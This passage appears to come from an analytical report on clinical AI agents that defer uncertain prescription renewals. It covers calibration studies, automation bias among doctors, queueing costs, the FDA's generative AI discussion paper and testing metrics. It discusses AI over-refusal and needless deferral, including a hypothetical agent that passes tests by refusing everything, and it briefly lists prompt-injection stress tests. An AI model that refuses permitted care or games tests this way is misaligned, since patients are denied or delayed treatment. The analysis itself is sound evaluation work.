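### Signals from outside the model's own statements

Supporters of measured uncertainty can accept these results and still defend the threshold. They can argue that a clinic need not rely on a model's choices and statements, which are poor guides to its errors. Other software can estimate the risk from the model's token probabilities, medical references or the patient's record, and then defer the case regardless of what the model would have done.

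MedAbstain offers some support. Machcha and colleagues used token probabilities and conformal prediction, with a 90% target, to build a set of plausible answers to each question. A larger set means more uncertainty. The results for GPT-4.1 on questions from AMBOSS, a medical study service, were as follows.

| Version of the question | Accuracy | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 2.4 |
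| Abstain option added | 74% | 2.7 |
| Key fact removed | 60% | 3.3 |
| Key fact removed and abstain option added | 60% | 4.1 |

All four OpenAI models in the study, including GPT-4.1, had a recorded abstention rate of zero in every version, which may partly reflect how the study recorded their answers. Adding an option tends to enlarge the sets by itself, but they also grew from the first row to the third, where the options stayed the same and the fact was removed. GPT-4.1's probabilities reflected the missing fact even though its answers did not, and an outside threshold could have used those probabilities.

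The signal depended on the prompt, though. When GPT-4.1 was told to reason step by step, its accuracy on the original questions rose to 82%, but its average set grew to 5.1 answers. Under the same prompt, GPT-4o mini's sets averaged 5.71 answers, or 6.71 with an abstain option. Every set apparently contained every option, so a clinic using that score would have deferred every patient.

Machcha's team showed that larger sets go with lower accuracy in averages across models and versions of the questions. Those averages can't establish whether a single model's errors fall on the questions with large sets, which is what a clinic needs to know. Oh and colleagues did measure ranking for individual tasks, in their customer-service tests, and found it weak. Also, OpenAI does not release token probabilities for its reasoning models, which are among those a clinic would most want to use, so Machcha's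 team had to leave them out.

A different kind of outside estimator checks whether the evidence is sufficient. Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KnowGuard*, built one from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines. They turned the guidelines into a knowledge graph, a network of about 22,000 medical terms joined by over 100,000 relationships, such as a drug and a disease it can cause. The system works in rounds:

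1. The agent starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.
2. After each reply from the patient, software searches the graph for relevant relationships and follows links from those it has already found.
3. It ranks them by their similarity to the reply, their relevance as judged by a language model, and their connection to earlier findings.
4. The agent reads the highest-ranked relationships with their source text, and either asks another question or gives a diagnosis.

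In one example, the search linked a patient's abdominal pain to an HIV drug that can inflame the pancreas.

Dang's team tested this on 3,061 cases from three datasets. With each method in its strongest version, KnowGuard was right in 72% to 74% of cases, depending on the dataset, and needed five to seven rounds. An agent that rated its own confidence on a descriptive scale was right in 61% to 66% after a number of rounds similar to KnowGuard's. An agent that judged only whether it was ready to answer was right in 65% to 73%, but needed 12 to 14 rounds.

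These are gains over self-assessment, but they don't show that KnowGuard can detect its own errors. The guidelines supply medical knowledge as well as a reason to stop or continue, so the added knowledge may explain the improvement. Dang and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of rounds, but did not report whether the agent's errors occurred in the cases where the evidence looked thin. They report that KnowGuard's confidence rose faster during a conversation than the self-rating agent's. They consider this an advantage, but it is one only if accuracy rose as fast.

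The estimator is also not fully independent, because a language model's judgement of relevance has the largest weight in the ranking, and the agent itself decides in the fourth step whether it has enough information. All the tests used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. More reading did not always make the agent more careful. When the researchers gave it whole documents instead of selected relationships, it stopped after two or three rounds and was right less than 60% of the time.

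The most dependable outside check for the ClinDet-Bench cases would be a short program that computes the lowest and highest possible scores. If the facts are entered correctly, it cannot mistake a harmless gap in the information for a serious one. Ghafouri's judges, which compare an agent's actions with the record, also caught most of the planted errors. Both examples support the reply that an outside check can catch errors that the model's own statements don't reveal. But the first is a fixed rule, the kind the other camp recommends, and the second looks for mismatches with the record. Neither gives the clinic a probability of error for the woman whose potassium supplement nobody thought to ask about.

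### Which models, and which patients

None of the five studies reports calibration figures. They cover the following models.

| Study | Newest models | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Accuracy and number of rounds |
| Machcha and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Qwen 3 | Abstention and average set size |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Abstention under different wordings |
| Watanabe and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Answers with missing data, and self-checks |
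| Yang and Wu | GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen 3.8 27B | Choice between deciding, asking and deferring |

None of the five includes the leading models of autumn 2026, which may well do better. The table of results for missing data also shows that models of a similar age can differ widely. But Guo's team found that accuracy improved faster than abstention as models grew, so a clinic shouldn't assume that a supplier's model with the best exam score is also better at judging when to abstain.

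Real patients are nearly absent too. The JAMA cases describe real people, but they are polished and come with a list of answers to choose from. The closest thing to evidence from practice is the first five months of Utah's pilot. Reviewing doctors thought that 69% of the requests Doctronic's system deferred did need a doctor, and wanted more information about only 9% of those it would have renewed. That separation is much better than any in the benchmarks. However, fixed rules triggered an unknown share of the deferrals, and the doctors could see the system's decision before they judged it. The whole system sorted requests fairly well by these figures, but the model's confidence may have contributed little.

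### Other patients and other hospitals

A confidence score can work on average but fail for one group of patients. The studies give few results by patient group, and Dang's team lists a full evaluation of fairness as future work. One of the team's three datasets consists of African medical questions. An agent that gave its confidence as a number answered 54% of these correctly, compared with 62% of questions from the US medical licensing exam. The two datasets differ in both questions and patients, so the results don't show which difference caused the gap.

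KnowGuard also gives extra weight to guidelines for the patient's apparent group, such as adolescents. Removing this feature changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset, but made conversations longer on two of them. The researchers say the full system does especially well on rare diseases, where the guidelines have the most to add.

Missing data could unintentionally produce a difference between groups. If models assume that anything unrecorded is normal, the error will most harm patients with the thinnest records, including people with no regular doctor.

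A confidence threshold that works at one site can fail at another, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 2% of the renewals to which the lisinopril agent gives 98% confidence are wrong, always because the patient uses a potassium-containing salt substitute that isn't in her record. The agent is then lent to a second clinic, where 8% of the patients with similar records use one. The agent can't distinguish these patients from the others, so it still reports 98% confidence and continues to renew their prescriptions, although the true risk is now four times the first clinic's 2% threshold.

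The second clinic could correct the figure by checking the agent against its own patients, since the agent may still rank cases as well as before. None of the five studies tried moving a threshold in this way. Machcha's team, for example, set the cut-off for its answer sets using questions from the same dataset it then used for testing.

Guo's team did compare the same models across datasets, and found that on average they abstained least on the JAMA cases, which were the most complex and the closest to practice. Adding "I don't know" lowered GPT-5.2's rate of wrong choices by two percentage points on licensing exam questions but raised it by three on the JAMA cases. Both effects reversed when the model reasoned step by step. A clinic that tuned its agent's caution on exam questions could not have predicted which of these effects it would get.

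## What happens to the cases an agent hands over

If the lisinopril agent defers a renewal it would have got wrong, its selective risk falls regardless of what the clinician then does with the case. But the case is safe only if the clinician notices what is wrong and gets to it before the delay itself causes harm. Supporters of uncertainty thresholds and supporters of clinician approval both assume that a case is safe once it reaches a person.

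### Doctors who received faulty advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how far doctors defer to a language model. The 44 participating physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to check their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

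*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% for the group with planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the whole gap came from the other three, where it would be about 28 points.

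The trial had no group without AI and no untrained group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone or whether the training helped. But even though the physicians were trained and free to ignore the advice, they still followed enough of it to do clearly worse.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes wrong advice convincing. They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then read CORA's answers and sources. For each question, they judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

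The table covers the decisions in which either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both.

| Physician's view of the sources | CORA right: physician corrected a wrong answer | CORA wrong: physician gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones when a source seemed to support CORA. They had good reason to trust such sources, because on questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

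Only 48 of these decisions involved wrong answers from CORA, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already persuaded by an answer may have rated its sources more generously. The result still matters for deferral. If an agent defers a case because it lacks the competence to handle it, its proposal is more likely than usual to be wrong, and a well-sourced proposal could lead the doctor to the same mistake. This gives some support to LaRocco and colleagues' idea of showing only the patient's data in such cases.

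Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI, and 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the resulting estimates seemed to be further from the truth. A clinic that hurries its reviewers might therefore see the usual number of mistakes and not notice that they had become worse.

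Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared notes by physicians who received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by physicians who did not. Software could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy what they were shown. But the reports may also have had little influence at all, and the comparison did not test how the doctors handled wrong advice.

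### Why a rarely wrong agent is hard to supervise

Suppose a doctor reviews 40 proposed lisinopril renewals a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. She meets an error about once every 25 working days. If she misses half of them, she catches one roughly every ten weeks. Between catches, every proposal looks correct to her, so checking can seem pointless.

Her clinic can't easily find out how well she is doing. About nine errors reach her in 220 working days. If she reports five, the clinic doesn't know whether there were only five or she missed four.

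The rate at which errors reach patients is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. If the agent is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, patients receive wrong decisions in 2% of cases. If the agent's error rate falls to 2% but the reviewer relaxes and misses four-fifths of the errors, that figure is 1.6%. The errors reaching patients fall by only a fifth, even though the agent makes 80% fewer. These figures are invented, and how much reviewers relax in practice is uncertain.

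An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that the effect can be large. Radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. When a later suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. However, the experiment did not test rare errors, because 12 of the 40 later suggestions were wrong.

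Pathologists did much better in a trial with a system that really was seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the system's predictions were wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 2.3%. In 12 of those 120, pathologists adopted the wrong prediction in a way that met the study's strict definition of harm. The pathologists could judge the tissue directly, but a doctor who approves renewals often sees only the record the agent used, so she has less chance of noticing what it missed.

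Deferring selected cases has an advantage over requiring a doctor to approve every one. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 proposed renewals are wrong. A doctor who reviews them all would find an error in one of every 20. If the agent defers 280 cases that include 40 of the errors, she would find an error in one of every seven, which gives her more reason to keep checking carefully. This advantage depends on the agent's ability to identify its own errors, for which the evidence is weak. Also, nobody checks the ten wrong renewals that the agent doesn't defer.

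### Penda Health's traffic lights

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring a correct warning. The best evidence on this comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual arrangement by having a language model check the clinician's decisions. Each alert is still a handover, because the software flags a case and leaves a person to deal with it.

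*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes software that sends a clinician's notes so far to GPT-4o whenever she finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red is for safety-critical problems, and she must read and acknowledge the message before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

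Penda set the threshold between red and yellow alerts by rewriting the prompt to include definitions and examples of each colour, not by choosing a numerical cutoff. Missing vital signs had to trigger a red alert, because a clinician can't choose tests sensibly without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts, which produced far too many. The gaps were real, but acting on every alert would have changed the clinics' way of working too drastically for staff to absorb, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

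Other faults appeared only in testing or use. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of notes the clinician was still writing, which produced another alert.

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in a study of 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

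The alerts had much less effect in the first month, when the fall in treatment errors was 4.3% and could have been due to chance. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Managers then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, and the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. Penda was also making the software faster and more reliable, so the drop can't be attributed to coaching alone.

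The final colours also show how much a silent alarm is worth.

| Colour at the end of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

AI Consult ranked these visits by risk fairly well, but a third of the visits whose treatment it marked green contained a treatment error. Its colour ratings for the choice of tests were unrelated to the error rate. The physicians who rated the visits agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

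*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool, with patient outcomes measured. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

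A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians who received the alerts were trained and had the authority to act on them. They followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, and in most cases the advice was sound but the response was not. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, which may explain some of this.

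### Harm from what nobody does

If a doctor misses an error in a case the agent hands over, the patient is about as badly off as if the agent had acted alone. If nobody acts on the case, the patient may be worse off. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured errors of both action and omission, using 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each case had a list of actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A severe error was either recommending an action that all three rated as severely harmful or omitting one whose absence they all thought could cause severe harm.

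The researchers tested 20 language models and four medical search tools. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, they also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

Abstention therefore carries a risk. If an agent declines such a case and nobody picks it up, the patient is no better off than with the adviser who recommends nothing. Omissions are also harder to spot than wrong advice because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

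The 37% figure would be far too high for lisinopril renewals, because the researchers chose clinically significant cases, and most people who ask for a repeat prescription are well. The scoring was also strict, and software often marked an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up.

The same team tested the people who would receive such cases. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some with conventional resources only. They did better with GPT-5.4 but still scored below the leading models working alone, partly because they left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had included all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the model's.

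That weakens the assumption that a deferred case goes to someone more reliable. On hard questions outside her specialty, a generalist may be more likely than the agent to omit something important. She may still be the right person to decide, since she can examine the patient and order a test, which the written cases did not allow.

### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on how soon a person should see a doctor, a decision that is entirely about handing over. They varied each of 60 clinician-written cases in 16 ways, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency.

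*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the service did well on the middle levels of urgency but rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent problems as more urgent. The underrated emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, according to the paper's abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reproduces.

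Moving a threshold can't correct both errors, because sending more people to hospital would catch more emergencies but also send more people who didn't need to go. Too many errors at both ends mean the service doesn't separate the cases well enough. One of the journal's peer reviewers suggested, in the published review file, that the service's training data had pulled its answers towards the middle. The lisinopril clinic's separate list of danger signs avoids part of this problem, because a swollen tongue sends the patient to urgent care regardless of how the model assesses the rest of her message.

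Over-refusal has a similar drawback to the needless referrals. In the ClinDet-Bench tests, Eminovic and colleagues' radiology workflows and Utah's pilot, some of the extra caution was applied to cases that didn't need it.

A patient whose question the agent needlessly refuses may wait, give up, or ask a general chatbot that has no scope limits. The agent's own error rate would not include any of these outcomes.

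### The queue behind a deferral

Suppose a large service receives 1,000 renewal requests a day and its agent defers 28% of them, as Utah's did in the pilot's first five months. If clinicians spend six minutes on each deferred case, they spend 280 × 6 = 1,680 minutes, or 28 hours, a day on deferrals. Utah's reviewers thought 31% of the deferrals there were needless. At that rate, clinicians would spend nearly nine of the 28 hours on patients whose prescriptions the agent could safely have renewed.

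Four clinicians who each spend seven hours a day on reviews could only just cover this. If one of them is ill for a day, 70 cases are left over and nobody has spare time to clear them. If the service tightens the threshold and the agent defers 32%, 40 cases are left over every day. After ten working days, 400 patients are waiting, which is almost a day and a half's work for all four clinicians.

Waits become long even before the clinicians are fully booked, because requests arrive unevenly and some cases take longer than others. The standard formula for a simple queue gives the average wait as the time per case multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the clinician's time in use. For one clinician who averages six minutes a case, it gives these waits:

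| Deferred cases per hour | Share of her time in use | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes |

Going from 8 to 9.5 cases an hour adds 19% to her work but makes the wait almost five times as long. The formula assumes random arrivals and widely varying case times. Real clinics will differ, but any queue gets much worse as spare time runs out.

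A long queue can raise the uncertainty threshold above which the agent should defer. In the lisinopril clinic, a wrong renewal has a loss of 50 and a deferral has a loss of 1. On a quiet day, when the clinician is wrong 1% of the time, the expected loss from deferring is 1 + 1% × 50 = 1.5, so the agent should act when its own risk of error is below 1.5/50, or 3%. If the queue is long, each deferral also delays everyone behind it, which might raise the loss from a deferral to 3, and hurry might raise the clinician's risk of error to 3%. The expected loss from deferring would then be 3 + 3% × 50 = 4.5, and the break-even point would rise to 9%.

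Most doctors would rightly refuse an agent that takes three times the risk because the clinic is short of staff. The formula compares only two options, and on a busy day both are bad. The clinic can instead cap the agent's risk and shorten the queue by adding staff, accepting fewer requests or having the agent collect missing facts before it defers. It can also sort the queue by how many tablets each patient has left, since a four-day wait matters little to someone with three weeks' supply.

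A stricter threshold can increase the total number of errors. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and the service has 28 clinician-hours a day under either threshold. These figures, like the others, are invented.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases deferred | 280 | 400 |
| Time for each | 6 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Wrong proposals the agent acts on | 10 | 6 |
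| Wrong proposals among the deferred cases | 40 | 44 |
| Share of these that hurried clinicians miss | 10% | 25% |
| Wrong renewals that reach patients | 10 + 4 = 14 | 6 + 11 = 17 |

The agent's selective risk falls from 10 in 720 (1.4%) to 6 in 600 (1%), so a clinic that watched only this figure would wrongly conclude that the stricter threshold was safer with its current staff. If the clinic had enough clinicians to keep spending six minutes on each of the 400 cases, and they still missed 10% of the errors, only about ten wrong renewals would reach patients. Those reviews would take 40 hours of clinicians' time a day. The right threshold can therefore differ between clinics that have the same agent and similar patients but different numbers of doctors.

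### When handing over reduces harm

Handing a case over reduces harm when the clinician can find out or do something that the agent can't, and has time to do it. When the agent hands over the case of the woman with the potassium supplement, a doctor can order a new blood test that afternoon. The doctor can help even if her judgement is no better than the agent's, because the test result is information that neither of them had.

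If the doctor receives the same case with the note "low confidence" and no way to order a test, she can only reread the record. Neither she nor the agent can know that the patient uses a salt substitute if the record doesn't mention it. If she approves the renewal, the patient faces the same risk as before, although the prescription is now in the doctor's name.

Delay can also replace one harm with another. Suppose a man has two tablets left, and the agent hands over his renewal only because his kidney test is a month overdue. If his case waits four days, the clinic avoids the small risk of renewing without the test, but he goes two days without treatment. The clinic could prevent this by letting the agent issue a one-week supply to patients who are merely overdue for a test. That requires a change to the agent's scope, since no adjustment of the uncertainty threshold would achieve it.

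Harm can also shift to patients the agent had no good reason to defer, such as those who wait behind 87 needless referrals. The clinic will notice this only if it follows deferred patients as closely as those whose prescriptions the agent renewed, and counts wrong decisions, days without tablets and unanswered requests for both groups in the same total.

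## Testing the limits before patients are exposed

A clinic can find many of its agent's faults by testing it on invented patients, if it first turns each limit into a claim that a test could prove false. Counting wrong decisions and days patients go without tablets reveals faults only after they have affected patients.

The claim "the agent handles emergencies safely" can't be tested until someone defines an emergency and decides how many misses are too many. A testable version has five parts: the hazard the limit should prevent, the rule, the test cases, the measure, and an acceptance criterion, which is the result the agent must reach. The examples below show these parts for two of the lisinopril agent's rules, using invented figures.

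| | Potassium rule | Swelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Lisinopril raises potassium that is already high and disturbs the heart's rhythm | A severe reaction closes the patient's airway while she waits for a renewal |
| Rule | No renewal without a potassium result less than twelve months old | A message that suggests swelling of the face, lips, tongue or throat gets an instruction to seek urgent care before any other reply |
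| Test cases | Results 364, 365 and 366 days old, no result, a result marked "pending", a result dated next year | 300 different patients who mention such swelling, some of them vaguely or late in the conversation, and 300 who mention something harmless, such as a bitten tongue |
| Measure | Renewals sent without a valid result | Emergencies missed, and harmless cases sent to urgent care |
| Acceptance criterion | None | No emergency missed, and at most 15 false alarms |

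Code enforces the potassium rule, so testing a hundredth patient with a 400-day-old result would add nothing. The tester looks instead for kinds of input the programmer forgot. The swelling rule depends on how software interprets free text, and no list can cover every way of describing a swollen tongue, so the tester needs a large sample and statistical analysis.

The clinic has to set the acceptance criterion before it sees any results. Otherwise, after three misses in 300, someone will argue that the rate is only 1% and that one of the patients was unclear. According to Hall Render, the FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI likewise envisages companies specifying the scope of testing, scoring rules, expert judges and acceptance criteria in advance.

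Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary, even though acceptance criteria should follow from the requirements a company sets when it designs a device. She thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or test methods.

The lisinopril clinic could set its criterion by deciding how many missed emergencies would be tolerable. Suppose it receives 20,000 requests a year and one in 1,000 mentions a dangerous swelling, making 20 emergencies a year. If the agent misses 5% of them, the clinic can expect one missed emergency every year. If it misses 1%, the clinic can expect one every five years. Doctors and patients can discuss whether either rate is tolerable.

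The FDA's paper suggests that criteria could also come from clinicians' performance. Many devices might have to perform as well as a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The clinic could give the 300 swelling messages to its nurses and count their misses. The comparison wouldn't help with the ban on zolpidem, though, because doctors are allowed to prescribe sleeping tablets.

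### The FDA's discussion paper

Companies do not have to follow the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which its web page describes as an attempt to get early input from outside the agency. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It does not set out the evidence the FDA expects in future applications, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it discusses. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency had received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

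The FDA's discussion paper may still predict later policy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, told the news site STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance". Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that this could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

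The paper places each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, in four steps: giving information without directing anyone to act, giving information that directs someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advising whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department is high, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke.

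The lisinopril agent would appear on this grid at least twice. It renews prescriptions with full autonomy, and the consequences are probably closer to those of the antibiotic than to those of the stroke treatment. It has less autonomy when it tells a patient whether a swollen lip needs an ambulance, but a wrong answer could kill her.

Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In her view, more autonomy means less oversight and therefore a higher probability that an error does harm. The probability of harm also depends on how often the software makes errors, which the grid leaves out. A function's position on the grid can therefore suggest how much testing it needs but not whether it is safe.

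The grid doesn't settle how much testing is needed either. Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much scrutiny it would expect in each region, or how the regions correspond to the three existing risk classes for devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that companies and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on the grid, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. The Chamber also fears that sharp jumps in requirements would encourage companies to design products to fall on the easier side of a line instead of to reduce risk. For instance, a company could add a button that lets a doctor approve forty renewals at once, which might move the agent from "autonomous" to "supervised" without making any renewal safer.

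The paper lists ten elements of testing before clinical use, and a company would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. Four of the elements directly concern limits. The first two columns below follow Innolitics, and the third applies these four elements to the lisinopril agent.

| Element | What the FDA wants tested | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| S.1, recognition of emergencies and escalation | How soon the device escalates as a conversation develops, whether it reassures too readily, and whether it escalates too little or too much | A patient mentions a cough in her first message and a tight throat in her fourth |
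| S.2, staying within scope | Hostile prompts, injected instructions, emotional pressure, gradual drift, and over-refusal | A patient begs for zolpidem because he has not slept since a funeral |
| S.3, calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence, for example about contested or outdated information | The agent retrieves a guideline that a newer one has replaced |
| A.1, agentic competencies | Planning within safe limits, recognising tool errors, and pausing for a person before irreversible actions | The pharmacy search fails halfway through a renewal |

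According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they act autonomously over several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. The agency has not proposed a separate framework for agents.

Under the paper's approach, a company would test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the language model inside it. WSGR explains that prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all change how a device performs. For the lisinopril agent, tests of the model alone might show it agreeing to supply zolpidem, but this fault cannot reach patients because the finished product has no tool for ordering the drug. Those tests would also miss a fault that can reach patients, such as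 the clinic's own code sending the model the wrong patient's potassium result, because the model might still apply the potassium rule perfectly.

These tests must count over-refusal as a failure because an agent could otherwise pass by refusing every request. Software that answered every message with "please contact the clinic" would never break a scope limit, but it could delay emergency care for a patient with a swollen tongue.

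### Five measures

When they discussed generative AI in 2024, the FDA's advisers wanted premarket evidence that included repeatability, uncertainty estimates, error rates, the severity of errors and stress tests, according to an FDA summary. Five measures cover most of what a clinic needs to know about an agent's limits.

- **Boundary-violation rate** = cases in which the agent gives a forbidden answer or takes a forbidden action ÷ all test cases that invite one.
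- **Over-refusal rate** = in-scope cases that the agent declines although it could have handled them safely ÷ all such cases.
- **Selective risk at a stated coverage** = wrong decisions ÷ in-scope cases the agent decides itself, reported with coverage, which is the cases it decides ÷ all in-scope cases.
- **Missed-emergency rate** = emergencies in which the agent does not direct the patient to urgent care in time ÷ all emergencies tested.
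- **Unsafe actions per completed task** = unsafe actions in all runs ÷ tasks the agent brings to the correct end, whether that is a renewal, a deferral or an emergency escalation.

The last measure includes unsafe actions from abandoned runs but divides by completed tasks, so an agent cannot improve its score by giving up. If an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, completes 200 and takes ten unsafe actions, it has taken one unsafe action per 100 attempts but five per 100 completed tasks. At that rate, a clinic that wants 1,000 completed renewals would have to accept about fifty unsafe actions.

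A single accuracy figure can hide every one of these measures. Suppose two agents take the same test of 1,000 requests. A renewal is safe in 860 of them. Another 40 are within scope but need a doctor for a reason no rule covers, as in the case of the woman with the potassium supplement. The other 100 include 80 that are outside the scope and 20 emergencies. Each agent makes 50 mistakes, and every unsafe mistake sends out one renewal.

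| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Over-refusal rate | 42 of 860 (4.9%) | 4 of 860 (0.5%) |
| Selective risk | 8 of 826 (1.0%) at 92% coverage | 10 of 866 (1.2%) at 96% coverage |
| Boundary-violation rate | 0 of 80 | 26 of 80 (33%) |
| Missed-emergency rate | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Unsafe actions per 100 completed tasks | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Agent A mostly wastes doctors' time, while agent B misses half the emergencies. Yet their accuracy is identical, and their selective risk is nearly the same because it includes only in-scope requests. Most requests in the test are routine, as they would be in a clinic, so an agent can do badly on the rare dangerous ones and still score well overall.

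Agent A missed no emergencies, but it was tested on only 20, so its true missed-emergency rate could plausibly be as high as one in seven.

### How many clean tests are enough

The FDA accepts in its paper that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in Digital Health Insights), so testers have to draw conclusions from a sample. The FDA also asks for advice on how large the samples should be when companies confirm a device's performance in clinical conditions. Lenz expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the main difficulty at that stage.

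Tests can miss violations that should almost never happen. If p is the true rate of violations and n is the number of independent tests, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)^n. For example, an agent that breaks its limit in 1% of requests has about an 8% chance of getting through 250 tests without a violation.

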